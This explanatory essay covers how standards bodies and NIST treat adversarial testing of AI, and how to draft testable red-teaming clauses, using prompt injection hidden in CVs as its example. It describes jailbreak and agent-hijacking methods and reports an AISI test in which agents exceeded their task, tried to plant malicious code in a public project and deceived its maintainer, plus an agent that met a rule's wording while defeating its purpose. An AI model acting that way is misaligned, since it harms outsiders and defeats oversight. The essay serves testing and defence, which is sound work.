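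One of these drafts is a new edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, formerly AI 100-2 and now SP 2400-102. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. This edition concentrates on agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers, and indexes attacks on them separately (NIST, 2026).

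These categories help a drafter write a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. The attacker who puts the white sentence in the CV wants a better rank, can change one document, knows nothing about the model's internals, and acts once the system is in use. A standard could require the provider to record the same details for every attacker it considers, and an auditor could easily check whether it had.

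NIST intends the catalogue to inform other standards, which can use its indexes to refer to individual attacks. A standard could require a provider to test each indexed attack or explain why it doesn't apply. But the tests would cover only attacks that somebody has already described.

NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes draft AI 800-1 as best practices for developers to manage the risk of misuse, in which people deliberately use their models to cause harm. The second public draft of AI 800-1 was open for comment until 15 March 2025. Testing for misuse is somewhat different, because a misuser doesn't need to attack a model that complies with harmful requests. Testers have to find out what harm the model could help with, as well as how hard it is to get past its refusals.

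### AI 800-2: detailed advice on benchmarks

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices, for setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, for running the evaluation, and for analysing and reporting the results. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics.

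Comments on NIST's January draft closed on 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. An international network of government AI institutes was still citing the draft in July.

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so the public can read only those that their senders released. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), sent with 17 other civil-society groups, probably has the most signatories. The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers to different houses according to race. It scored the answers automatically, then checked the raw data by hand and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

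The groups asked NIST to recommend human review, red teaming and field testing in addition to benchmarks wherever a system is used for high-stakes decisions, such as those on housing or jobs. They also wanted advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. One housing test is limited evidence, but it shows a general weakness of automatic scoring, which counts only the failures its designer thought of. Elsewhere in the letter, the groups requested mandatory assessments, which voluntary guidance can't impose.

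*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers, argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. The difference matters for adversarial testing. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 95% of requests for a card number. The first always complies with the same 5% of requests, and its developer can work on those. The second complies with any request about 5% of the time, so an attacker only has to keep asking. A benchmark that sends each request once would give both chatbots about the same score.

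NIST promised to cover further types of evaluation, and its next guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment on 24 November. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system compared with, say, an internet search. An uplift study can show whether a model would make a dangerous amateur more capable, but not whether the amateur could get past the model's safeguards.

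Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. It is meant to be customisable, so two organisations could both follow it and run entirely different tests.

### Zero drafts: from NIST back to SC 42

NIST also writes proposals, called zero drafts, for standards bodies to develop. It hopes that starting from a thorough text will speed up the committees and bring in people who don't normally take part. One of the two drafts in its pilot project is on AI testing. NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the project, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor.

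By the end of July 2026, NIST's zero draft on documentation had reached a full public draft. According to NIST, its zero draft on testing was still an outline and would not focus on specific methods. NIST's *Outline* (2025) explains that the field is developing too quickly for a detailed technical standard.

The outline's most important contribution here is to define testing as one method of evaluation that must follow a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Sending a chatbot the same 200 requests for a card number would be testing. A week of improvised attacks would not, though it could be evaluation if the team clearly documented its method and criteria.

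This distinction is clear and would suit auditors, but it conflicts with the ordinary use of "adversarial testing", the term in Article 55 of the AI Act. If SC 42 adopted NIST's definition, a provider could argue that the term covers only a fixed set of scripted attacks. An ISO definition wouldn't bind a court interpreting EU law, but the provider could cite it as a reputable source.

NIST also notes in its outline that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with its uses in other fields. The zero draft is supposed to avoid these inconsistencies, but NIST doesn't choose a definition in the outline.

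The outline is more useful on what to test. An organisation that examines only the model to find out whether a system is secure will miss weaknesses in the infrastructure around it. The outline's list of things to document includes several that a red team could record without following a script: what the evaluators could not measure, how far the results generalise, and why they prioritised one objective over another.

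### AITE: tests on hidden data

On 24 July 2026 NIST issued the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The road map describes a voluntary programme in which some participants supply unpublished data and a task, and others submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard.

If NIST held 500 unpublished attacks on hiring systems, a provider couldn't train its model on them. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the attacks were any good, and the set would still be fixed, like any benchmark.

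AITE does not do this yet. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tasks. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* calls it a tool for safety analysis, but reports that the first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST itself describes AITE as a way to measure performance, and its road map does not mention attacks.

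On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalized a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date on which companies would start using the framework. Because the text is unreleased, outside auditors can't check companies against any provisions it may contain on adversarial testing.

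### What the government institutes left out

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing governments have to an agreed method. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. The document is for outside evaluators and covers existing automated evaluations.

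The scope excludes red-team testing, even when a program can do it, for example by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of agents, uplift studies, tests of a model's tendencies, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results.

Some of its advice would still improve an adversarial test. It recommends that evaluators develop their prompts on one set of items and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A red team that refines a jailbreak on 20 harmful requests, then reports its success on the same 20, will probably overstate how well the jailbreak works on others. The document also advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, which jailbreaks they tried and what effect these had.

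The network explains the exclusion by saying that new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and adds that it may cover the other areas later. The institutes do carry out red teaming. On its page about Part 8, BSI cites a red-teaming guide that Japan's institute published in October 2024, and notes that the institutes typically combine several methods.

Governments and standards bodies have not yet published a shared method for searching for attacks, and this gap appears too often to be an accident of scope. NIST chose benchmarks for its first evaluation guide and uplift for the next, and its zero draft avoids specific methods altogether. SC 42 has published its overview of testing but not its guidance on red teaming. Governments and standards bodies can evidently agree on how to run a fixed set of questions and record the answers, but without a similar agreement on how to search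 for attacks, a provider can't cite an international consensus as proof that its red team did enough.

### The same words in different documents

The bodies also differ over what the testing terms cover, and NIST itself uses "red teaming" in more than one way. Its glossary defines the term loosely, but ARIA, its programme for studying how AI systems behave in realistic use, separates red teaming from model testing and field testing. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red teaming probes adversarial or malicious use, and field testing observes people using the system in realistic scenarios.

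| Body and document | "Adversarial testing" | "Red teaming" |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, prEN 18282 | Has its own heading but no definition | Comes under a separate heading, "composite and red-team testing" |
| SC 42, Part 7 | Not mentioned in the scope | Applies to all AI systems; definition still to come |
| SC 42, Part 8 proposal | Not used as a term | Probing a system through prompts; excludes data poisoning |
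| NIST, glossary | No part of the red-teaming definition | A structured effort to find flaws, with or without an opponent |
| NIST, testing outline | Not defined, but any "testing" must be repeatable | A term with inconsistent uses |
| NIST, ARIA | Not used as a term | Probing for adversarial or malicious use |
| International network | Not used as a term | "Adversarial probing" for vulnerabilities, partly automated |

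Suppose a provider writes a program that submits 500 stored CVs with hidden instructions and counts how many reach the top ten. The international network would probably call this automated red-team testing. Under the Part 8 proposal it looks more like benchmarking, because the target is fixed in advance, and under NIST's outline it is plainly testing. If the provider's engineers instead add false examples to the training data to see whether anyone notices, that may well count as red teaming under Part 7, but not under Part 8.

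A contract that asks only for "red teaming in line with ISO/IEC 42119" would leave the buyer and supplier to argue over what testing the buyer had paid for. The drafter can prevent this by describing the work, including which parts of the system testers may attack and whether they must adapt their attacks to the system's answers.

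## Writing a testing requirement that can be failed

Suppose a standard has to protect CV-ranking software against hidden instructions. A drafter in a hurry might write:

> The provider shall carry out appropriate adversarial testing, taking account of the state of the art.

If a testing requirement is vague, only a provider that did no testing would clearly fail it, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about any other provider. A good requirement is specific enough that an auditor can describe a failing file before opening the provider's.

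*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that a document containing only guidance can't provide a presumption of conformity. The JRC wants standards to set security objectives, specify how testing should verify them, and give criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds. It doesn't expect standards to prescribe security measures or pass marks for every high-risk system.

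In a clause like this, the standard sets the questions and the rules for answering them, and the provider fills in the values. The auditor can fail the provider for a missing answer, an answer that breaks the rules, or a test result outside the stated limit.

### Process, performance and argument

A process requirement prescribes steps, such as having two testers attack the system for ten working days before each release. Auditors can easily check this against contracts, timesheets and dated logs. A provider can game it by having the testers spend the ten days repeating attacks they know the system withstands. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that organisations tend to optimise whatever auditors measure and neglect the security it is meant to reflect.

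A performance requirement sets a result, for example that hidden instructions succeed in less than 2% of attempts. The auditor mostly has to count successful attacks, and the provider can choose its own defences. The requirement also applies to the product rather than the company, as the Commission prefers. But a provider can lower the rate by testing with weaker attacks instead of strengthening the system. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

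An argument requirement makes the provider explain why its testing is enough. One form is the safety case, which links a claim that a risk is acceptable to the evidence for it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. In its argument, a provider can address questions that the requirement's drafters didn't anticipate. An auditor can easily check that every claim cites evidence and that the evidence exists, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether it supports the claim. A provider can exploit this by submitting a long, polished argument that omits its weakest point.

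A clause on adversarial testing needs process, performance and argument requirements. Process requirements suit the search for attacks, because a low success rate can't show that the testers searched well. A performance requirement suits the final count. The clause should require argument only for the values that the provider chose for itself, and should word that requirement narrowly. A provider could answer "Explain why the testing is sufficient" with an essay, but it would fail "State why no stronger attacker is reasonably foreseeable, and cite the evidence" if it cited no evidence.

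### The system and its version

A hiring system may consist of a language model, written instructions for it, a program that converts PDFs to plain text, and a filter for suspicious phrases. If the conversion program drops white text, a sentence hidden that way never reaches the model, and testing the model alone would overstate the danger. If the provider later replaces the conversion program, the old test results no longer apply to the product. JRC wants standards to define security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially where defences for single components can't be perfect. The clause should therefore require a test of the complete system and a record of every component's version.

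The record should also include the settings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of settings. Under most combinations, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time. But when the researchers tried each request 49 times, the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as they made the model's answers more random. Two honest testers could therefore report different results for the same model because a single setting differed.

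### The attacker's knowledge, access and budget

For the threat model, the drafter has to decide how much the applicant knows about the hiring system and how hard they will try.

Gekker and colleagues propose matching the test to the strength of the expected attacker. Their paper draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. It distinguishes persistent groups without state backing, leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and states with large resources. For each level, a specification would set the red team's size, expertise and access to internal code, the kinds of attack it may use, and the length of the exercise. The paper leaves most of the numbers to whoever writes the specification.

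No commercial red team can fully imitate a well-resourced state, so the proposal gives the testers a head start. They may receive an insider's login, full knowledge of the system, or the kind of network access an attacker would gain from an undiscovered flaw. The same method is useful against much weaker attackers, such as job applicants. A tester has two weeks to find a sentence that fools the hiring system, while thousands of applicants have years and can share what works. Showing the tester the system's written instructions makes up for some of that difference.

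The proposal mainly concerns the theft of models from AI companies, so its three levels don't fit a hiring system. A drafter could scale the test in the same way with levels like these, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| Attacker | What the testers know | What they may do | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who copies a trick from the internet | The job advertisement | Edit a CV, with no feedback | One tester, two days |
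| Applicant who keeps trying | Also the system's instructions and the rank after each attempt | Rewrite and resubmit | Two testers, ten days |
| Company that sells "optimised" CVs | Also how the model and filters work | Practise on a private copy and run a program that searches for effective sentences | Three testers including a specialist, 20 days, stated computing power |

The provider would choose a row and justify ignoring the rows below it. A provider whose customers fill thousands of vacancies a year would struggle to argue that nobody will ever sell optimised CVs.

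Gekker and colleagues want specifications to be explicit about resources and permissions. They argue that vague guidance lets an organisation give the exercise too few resources, impose unrealistic restrictions on the testers and still claim compliance. They also acknowledge that some organisations will reject rules that are too rigid. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. RAND, where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check for this. A drafter should be more wary of this conflict when setting the length and price of a test than when deciding which items to include in a specification.

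The clause should also state the minimum access that testers must receive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. If the clause lists what testers must receive, an auditor can ask them whether they received it.

The attack budget must also define what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They found a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the older one was scored on a single answer. When they repeated requests up to 50 times each with no special technique, 83% of the requests succeeded at least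 once on one Llama 2 model.

If a hidden sentence in a job application works 2% of the time and an applicant sends it to 50 employers, the chance of reaching at least one shortlist by cheating is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. The clause must therefore specify whether its limit applies to each attempt or to each attacker.

### What counts as a successful attack

Testers can report a high success rate without having found much harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' usage policies. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven of the others borderline and two harmless. Another prompt in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

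Grading adds errors of its own, and a program that grades the answers may make more mistakes with one system than with another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time. Even a grader that is right about 80% of the time on both could report 46% for one and 60% for the other, because most of its errors on the first are missed successes, while most of its errors on the second are failed attacks counted as successes. A clause that allows automatic grading should require the provider to measure both kinds of error for the system under test.

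The hiring example can avoid this problem because a rank is a number, so no one has to decide whether the applicant was "unqualified". Suppose each test ranks one CV against 200 others. An attack succeeds if a CV that ranks below 50th without the hidden sentence reaches the top ten with it. The system may rank the same CV differently from one run to the next, so the testers first run each CV five times without the hidden sentence and use only those that rank below 50th every time.

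A provider could still game this definition by testing with a small shortlist. If employers usually interview 20 people, a sentence that lifts a CV to 15th place gets the applicant an interview, but a test with a shortlist of fewer than 15 wouldn't count it as a success. The clause should require the cut-off to match the size of shortlist that employers use.

The attacks must also suit the product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) write in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that testers should attack a banking chatbot with questions about banking. If testers submitted a thousand CVs containing requests for bomb recipes to a hiring system, it would score very well, but they would learn nothing about how it ranks candidates.

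### The acceptance criterion

Suppose the provider wants to show that attacks succeed less than 2% of the time, and its testers make 1,000 attempts. If the rule allows up to 20 successes (2% of 1,000), a system with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass about 56% of the time, because the number of successes varies by chance.

To show the result with 95% confidence, the rule must give a system whose true rate is 2% or more at most a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is 2%, the probability of at most *c* successes is:

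P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c

For 12 successes this gives 3.8%, and for 13 it gives 6.4%. The provider may therefore allow 12 successes.

| True success rate | Chance of passing if 12 are allowed | Chance of passing if 20 are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 0.3% | 18% |

Under the stricter rule, a system with a true rate of 1% fails the test about one time in five, even though it comfortably meets the target. A provider that wants to be nearly certain of passing needs a much better system or a larger test.

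The calculation depends on independent attempts, but a red team's attempts aren't independent if it learns from each failure. The clause can solve this by separating the search from the count. In the search, the testers improvise for ten days to find the most effective sentence they can. In the count, they put that sentence into 1,000 new CVs, chosen at random, and change nothing. The result is more relevant than an average over good and bad attacks, because an applicant who buys a tested trick would also use the best sentence available. However, it applies only to that sentence, and a better search might have found a worse problem.

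The 2% limit needs a justification. If 20 applicants for each job hide the sentence and each has a 2% chance of success, at least one will reach the shortlist in about a third of vacancies, which an employer may find unacceptable. The clause should require the provider to do this calculation with realistic numbers and to record the chosen limit, with the date, before testing starts.

### When to stop, fix and test again

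The testers search until they have used the whole budget. If they could stop at the first success, they might miss a sentence that works ten times as often. Letting them stop after a week without a success would give the provider a reason to want such a week.

The count ends after 1,000 attempts, or it can end earlier at the thirteenth success, because the system has then failed. The clause must also make the first count final. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a success rate describes only one session and may not be reproducible for an audit. A provider could exploit this by repeating the count until the system passed. If the true success rate were 2%, 20 counts would give the provider a slightly better than even chance of at least one pass.

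After a failure, the provider has to change something. Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines that depend on severity, for example two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. They also want rules for weaknesses that the testers noticed but couldn't exploit, and for findings that call for a redesign instead of a patch. Deadlines are more useful for systems that customers already use than for unreleased ones, where a ban on selling the system until it passes matters more.

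Because many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, the clause shouldn't require the provider to remove the weakness from the model. The provider of the hiring system could instead convert every CV into an image and read back only the visible text. The retest needs a new search for attacks as well as a new count, because a provider that blocked only the sentence that worked before would pass a repeat of the old test.

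### The record

Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse. They observe that errors in a success rate are often impossible to correct without very detailed logs. A summary such as "11 successes in 1,000 attempts" would therefore not be enough. The clause should require a log of every attempt, successful or not, with the date, the system version, both versions of the CV and both ranks. A second auditor can then reapply the definition of success and should get the same count.

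### Preventing harm during the test

Requiring realistic attackers and generous access also makes the test more dangerous, particularly if an AI agent carries out the attacks. An agent looking for sentences that work on the software being tested might send trial CVs to real employers that use it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused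 the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The test set-up allowed the agents onto the internet, so they hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

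AISI cautions that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, but it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. Later that month, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

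Written instructions can't provide that protection. In separate incidents, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and emergency shutdown procedures that the operators have already tested.

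Containment can make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so the test may understate the danger. That is why AISI had allowed access. It now requires a reason for each decision to grant it. A standard could likewise require the provider to list the connections a test needs, justify each one and block the rest. An auditor could then compare that list with the network logs.

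### A stronger clause

For the hiring system, with the persistent applicant from the table as the attacker, the clause might read:

> The provider shall test the complete system in the version and settings it intends to sell, and shall record the version of every component. It shall give the testers the system's written instructions and show them the rank of each CV they submit. Two testers shall each spend ten working days searching for hidden instructions that raise a CV's rank. They shall try their best instructions on the same 50 CVs and select the most successful, drawing lots if there is a tie. An attack succeeds if a CV that ranked below 50th among 200 others in five runs without the hidden instruction reaches the top ten with it. The testers shall try the selected instruction once in each of 1,000 randomly chosen CVs not used in the search. The system fails at the thirteenth success,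 and the first count is final. If the system fails, the provider shall not sell it until it has changed the system and the changed system has passed a new search and count. The provider shall sign and date all limits and its reasons for them before the search begins, and shall log every attempt. The testers shall use invented CVs on a copy of the system that has no connection to any employer. Before testing starts, the provider shall check this isolation and try out the emergency stop. A person shall monitor any automated attacker while it runs.

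The clause would fit easily into the four pages on testing in clause 11 of prEN 18282. But a standard for every kind of high-risk system couldn't include these numbers, since software that grades exams has no top ten. It could keep the eight items, leave the values blank and add rules for filling them in, including the formula for the permitted number of successes. A separate standard for hiring software could then set the values.

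Unskilled testers could still follow every step, find only a feeble sentence and let the system pass easily.

The committee can check whether auditors would agree on a verdict before it publishes the clause. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors of AI security reach consistent results, and a small version would take a committee a few days. It could give several auditors the same invented test files, including one in which the provider passed only on its second count and one in which the testers reused CVs from the search. If the auditors reach different verdicts on a file, the committee should ask each of them which sentence of the clause they relied on, and rewrite those sentences.

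## How much testing is enough

The clause for hiring software gives two testers ten days each to look for attacks, but nothing in it shows that ten days is enough. There is no accepted measure of how much adversarial testing is sufficient. Drafters can borrow calculations from software engineering, statistics and ecology, and an auditor can check the resulting numbers, but these calculations all rest on assumptions that an attacker has a strong incentive to violate.

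### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

An ordinary program consists largely of branches, such as "if the applicant is under 18, reject the form". A programmer may have made a mistake in any of them, so the share of lines or branches that the tests have run shows roughly how much of the program is still unchecked.

A language model's code is mostly arithmetic that runs in full whatever the user types. The model's answer depends on billions of numbers learned in training, and no specific line of code makes it reveal a card number when someone asks for it in a story. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs ran all the code of every neural network tested.

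*DeepXplore* instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that respond to at least one test input. The same ten inputs never reached more than 34%, so the new measure looked more demanding. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%, and it reports unusual behaviour found even after full coverage. Coverage depends heavily on the network and on how strongly a unit must respond to count.

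The evidence for coverage measures on language models is mostly discouraging. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on five models. Adversarial inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly detected that an input was new. They were better at showing whether a set of tests was varied, succeeding in 26 or 30 of 33 set-ups, depending on the kind of variety.

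*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is more favourable to neuron coverage. It reports that jailbreak attempts and normal requests activate a model differently enough for a program to tell them apart with 94% accuracy. That could help a provider detect attacks, but it doesn't show how many kinds of attack the testers have yet to try. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which a provider that rents its model from another company may not have.

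### A grid of conditions

Testers can divide up the conditions of an attack instead of the model. Suppose a chatbot provider lists 12 types of attack, 10 harms, 8 languages and 4 interfaces, such as a website and a phone app. A grid of every combination has 12 × 10 × 8 × 4 = 3,840 cells. At 15 minutes per cell, one tester would need 24 working weeks to try each cell once.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, takes less work. It requires every pair of conditions to occur together in at least one test, so testers try each attack in each language and each harm through each interface. This takes at least 120 tests, because there are 12 × 10 = 120 pairs of attack and harm and each test can cover only one of them. If the testers arrange the languages and interfaces carefully, the same 120 tests can cover all 416 pairs in less than a week's work.

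Pairwise testing assumes that most faults need no more than two conditions to appear. It can easily miss a weakness that needs three, such as a role-play that produces weapons advice only in Welsh. A set of 120 tests covers at most an eighth of the 960 combinations of attack, harm and language. An attacker who knows that testers work this way will try the unusual combinations.

One test per cell also reveals little, because a model's answers vary. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail a single test 95% of the time. To exclude a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 attempts that all fail. Doing this in every cell would take about 1.15 million attempts, and doing it for only the 120 pairwise tests would still take 35,880.

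The bigger problem is that the grid contains only attacks and harms that somebody thought of. Some published coverage scores are much coarser than this one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories the tests triggered, so six successful prompts, one per category, could produce a full score. A standard can still use a grid to expose omissions, such as a voice interface that nobody tested in Polish. It should require the provider to report the result as coverage of a named list and to justify what is on it.

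### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers make *n* attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest success rate that the testers can't exclude with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a series of independent attempts produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No failures in 1,000 attempts therefore puts the rate below about 0.3%.

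Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful response, and seven of the eight sets are large enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995, more than any of the sets contains. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a test with 100,000 prompts would still miss it 37% of the time. Fixed tests can therefore support claims about common failures but not about very rare ones, which would take impractically many prompts.

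The attempts are rarely independent, because people who write test prompts reuse their ideas. Suppose 520 prompts consist of about 20 ideas, each reworded about 25 times, and rewordings of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is a modest 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

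An auditor also has to check what the provider counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported in the document published with Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

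#### A week of improvised attacks counts once

The formula fits improvised red teaming worst of all. Kaur argues that when a tester bases each attempt on the last answer, the whole campaign is one trial, however many prompts it contains. Counted as one trial, a week of 2,000 failed attempts rules out only a success rate above 95% for such campaigns, not a rate above 3/2,000 per attempt. Five campaigns by separate teams, all without a success, lower the limit to 45%.

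A single red-teaming campaign can be strong evidence if the team is known to be good at telling weak systems from sound ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a team's failure to break a system therefore requires knowing its success rates against both weak and sound systems.

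To estimate the first of these rates, the team must try its method on a positive control, a system with a known weakness. Kaur found that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report their testers' success rates against them. A standard could require the provider to plant a weakness in a copy of its product and record whether the testers found it.

#### A clean result depends on the rule

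*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports on an AI agent that had to obey written rules. One rule was never broken in 456 runs, which by the formula would put its violation rate below 0.7%. The paper doesn't claim this rate for real use, because the runs were clustered by task and nobody knew which situations the agent would meet after deployment. The agent also never broke a rule that required it to check its usage before refuelling, but in one run it took the reading and then refuelled contrary to it. This followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose, and a program that checked only the wording would have missed it however many runs were done.

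### The test items and the wider class

The formula treats the attempts as a random sample but does not specify the population they are drawn from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, issued in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the broader set of similar questions.

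Suppose a chatbot refuses 190 of 200 requests for a card number. The refusal rate for those 200 requests is 95%, and the provider can measure it as precisely as it likes by rerunning them. If the 200 are a random sample of all requests of that kind, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate across all such requests is about 92% to 98%. Rerunning the same 200 can narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the requests that aren't in the test.

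Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the NIST document, applied the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, so two models can differ clearly on the test questions but not on the wider class. They also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

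A law that requires a resilient system covers the wider class of questions, so a testing clause should name that class and require the interval for it. But generalized accuracy is still an average over similar questions, and an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. If a chatbot fails only when someone asks in rhyme, rhyming requests may be too rare to affect the average much until more people learn that they work.

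Nobody can easily check how closely test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of the queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

### Attackers who keep trying

Small chances add up over repeated tries, as with the hidden sentence sent to 50 employers. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

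By the clean-result formula, a provider with 1,000 clean attempts still can't exclude a success rate of 0.3%, at which an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance of success, the provider would need about 300,000 clean attempts. In general, it needs about 3*B*/*ε*, where *B* is the attacker's number of tries and *ε* is the highest chance of success the provider will accept.

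Providers should calculate the effect of repetition for each task separately, not from an average, because real attempts are not equally likely to succeed. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, NIST's AI centre, tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program, by hiding instructions in the data it read. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so some tasks were evidently much harder to trigger than others.

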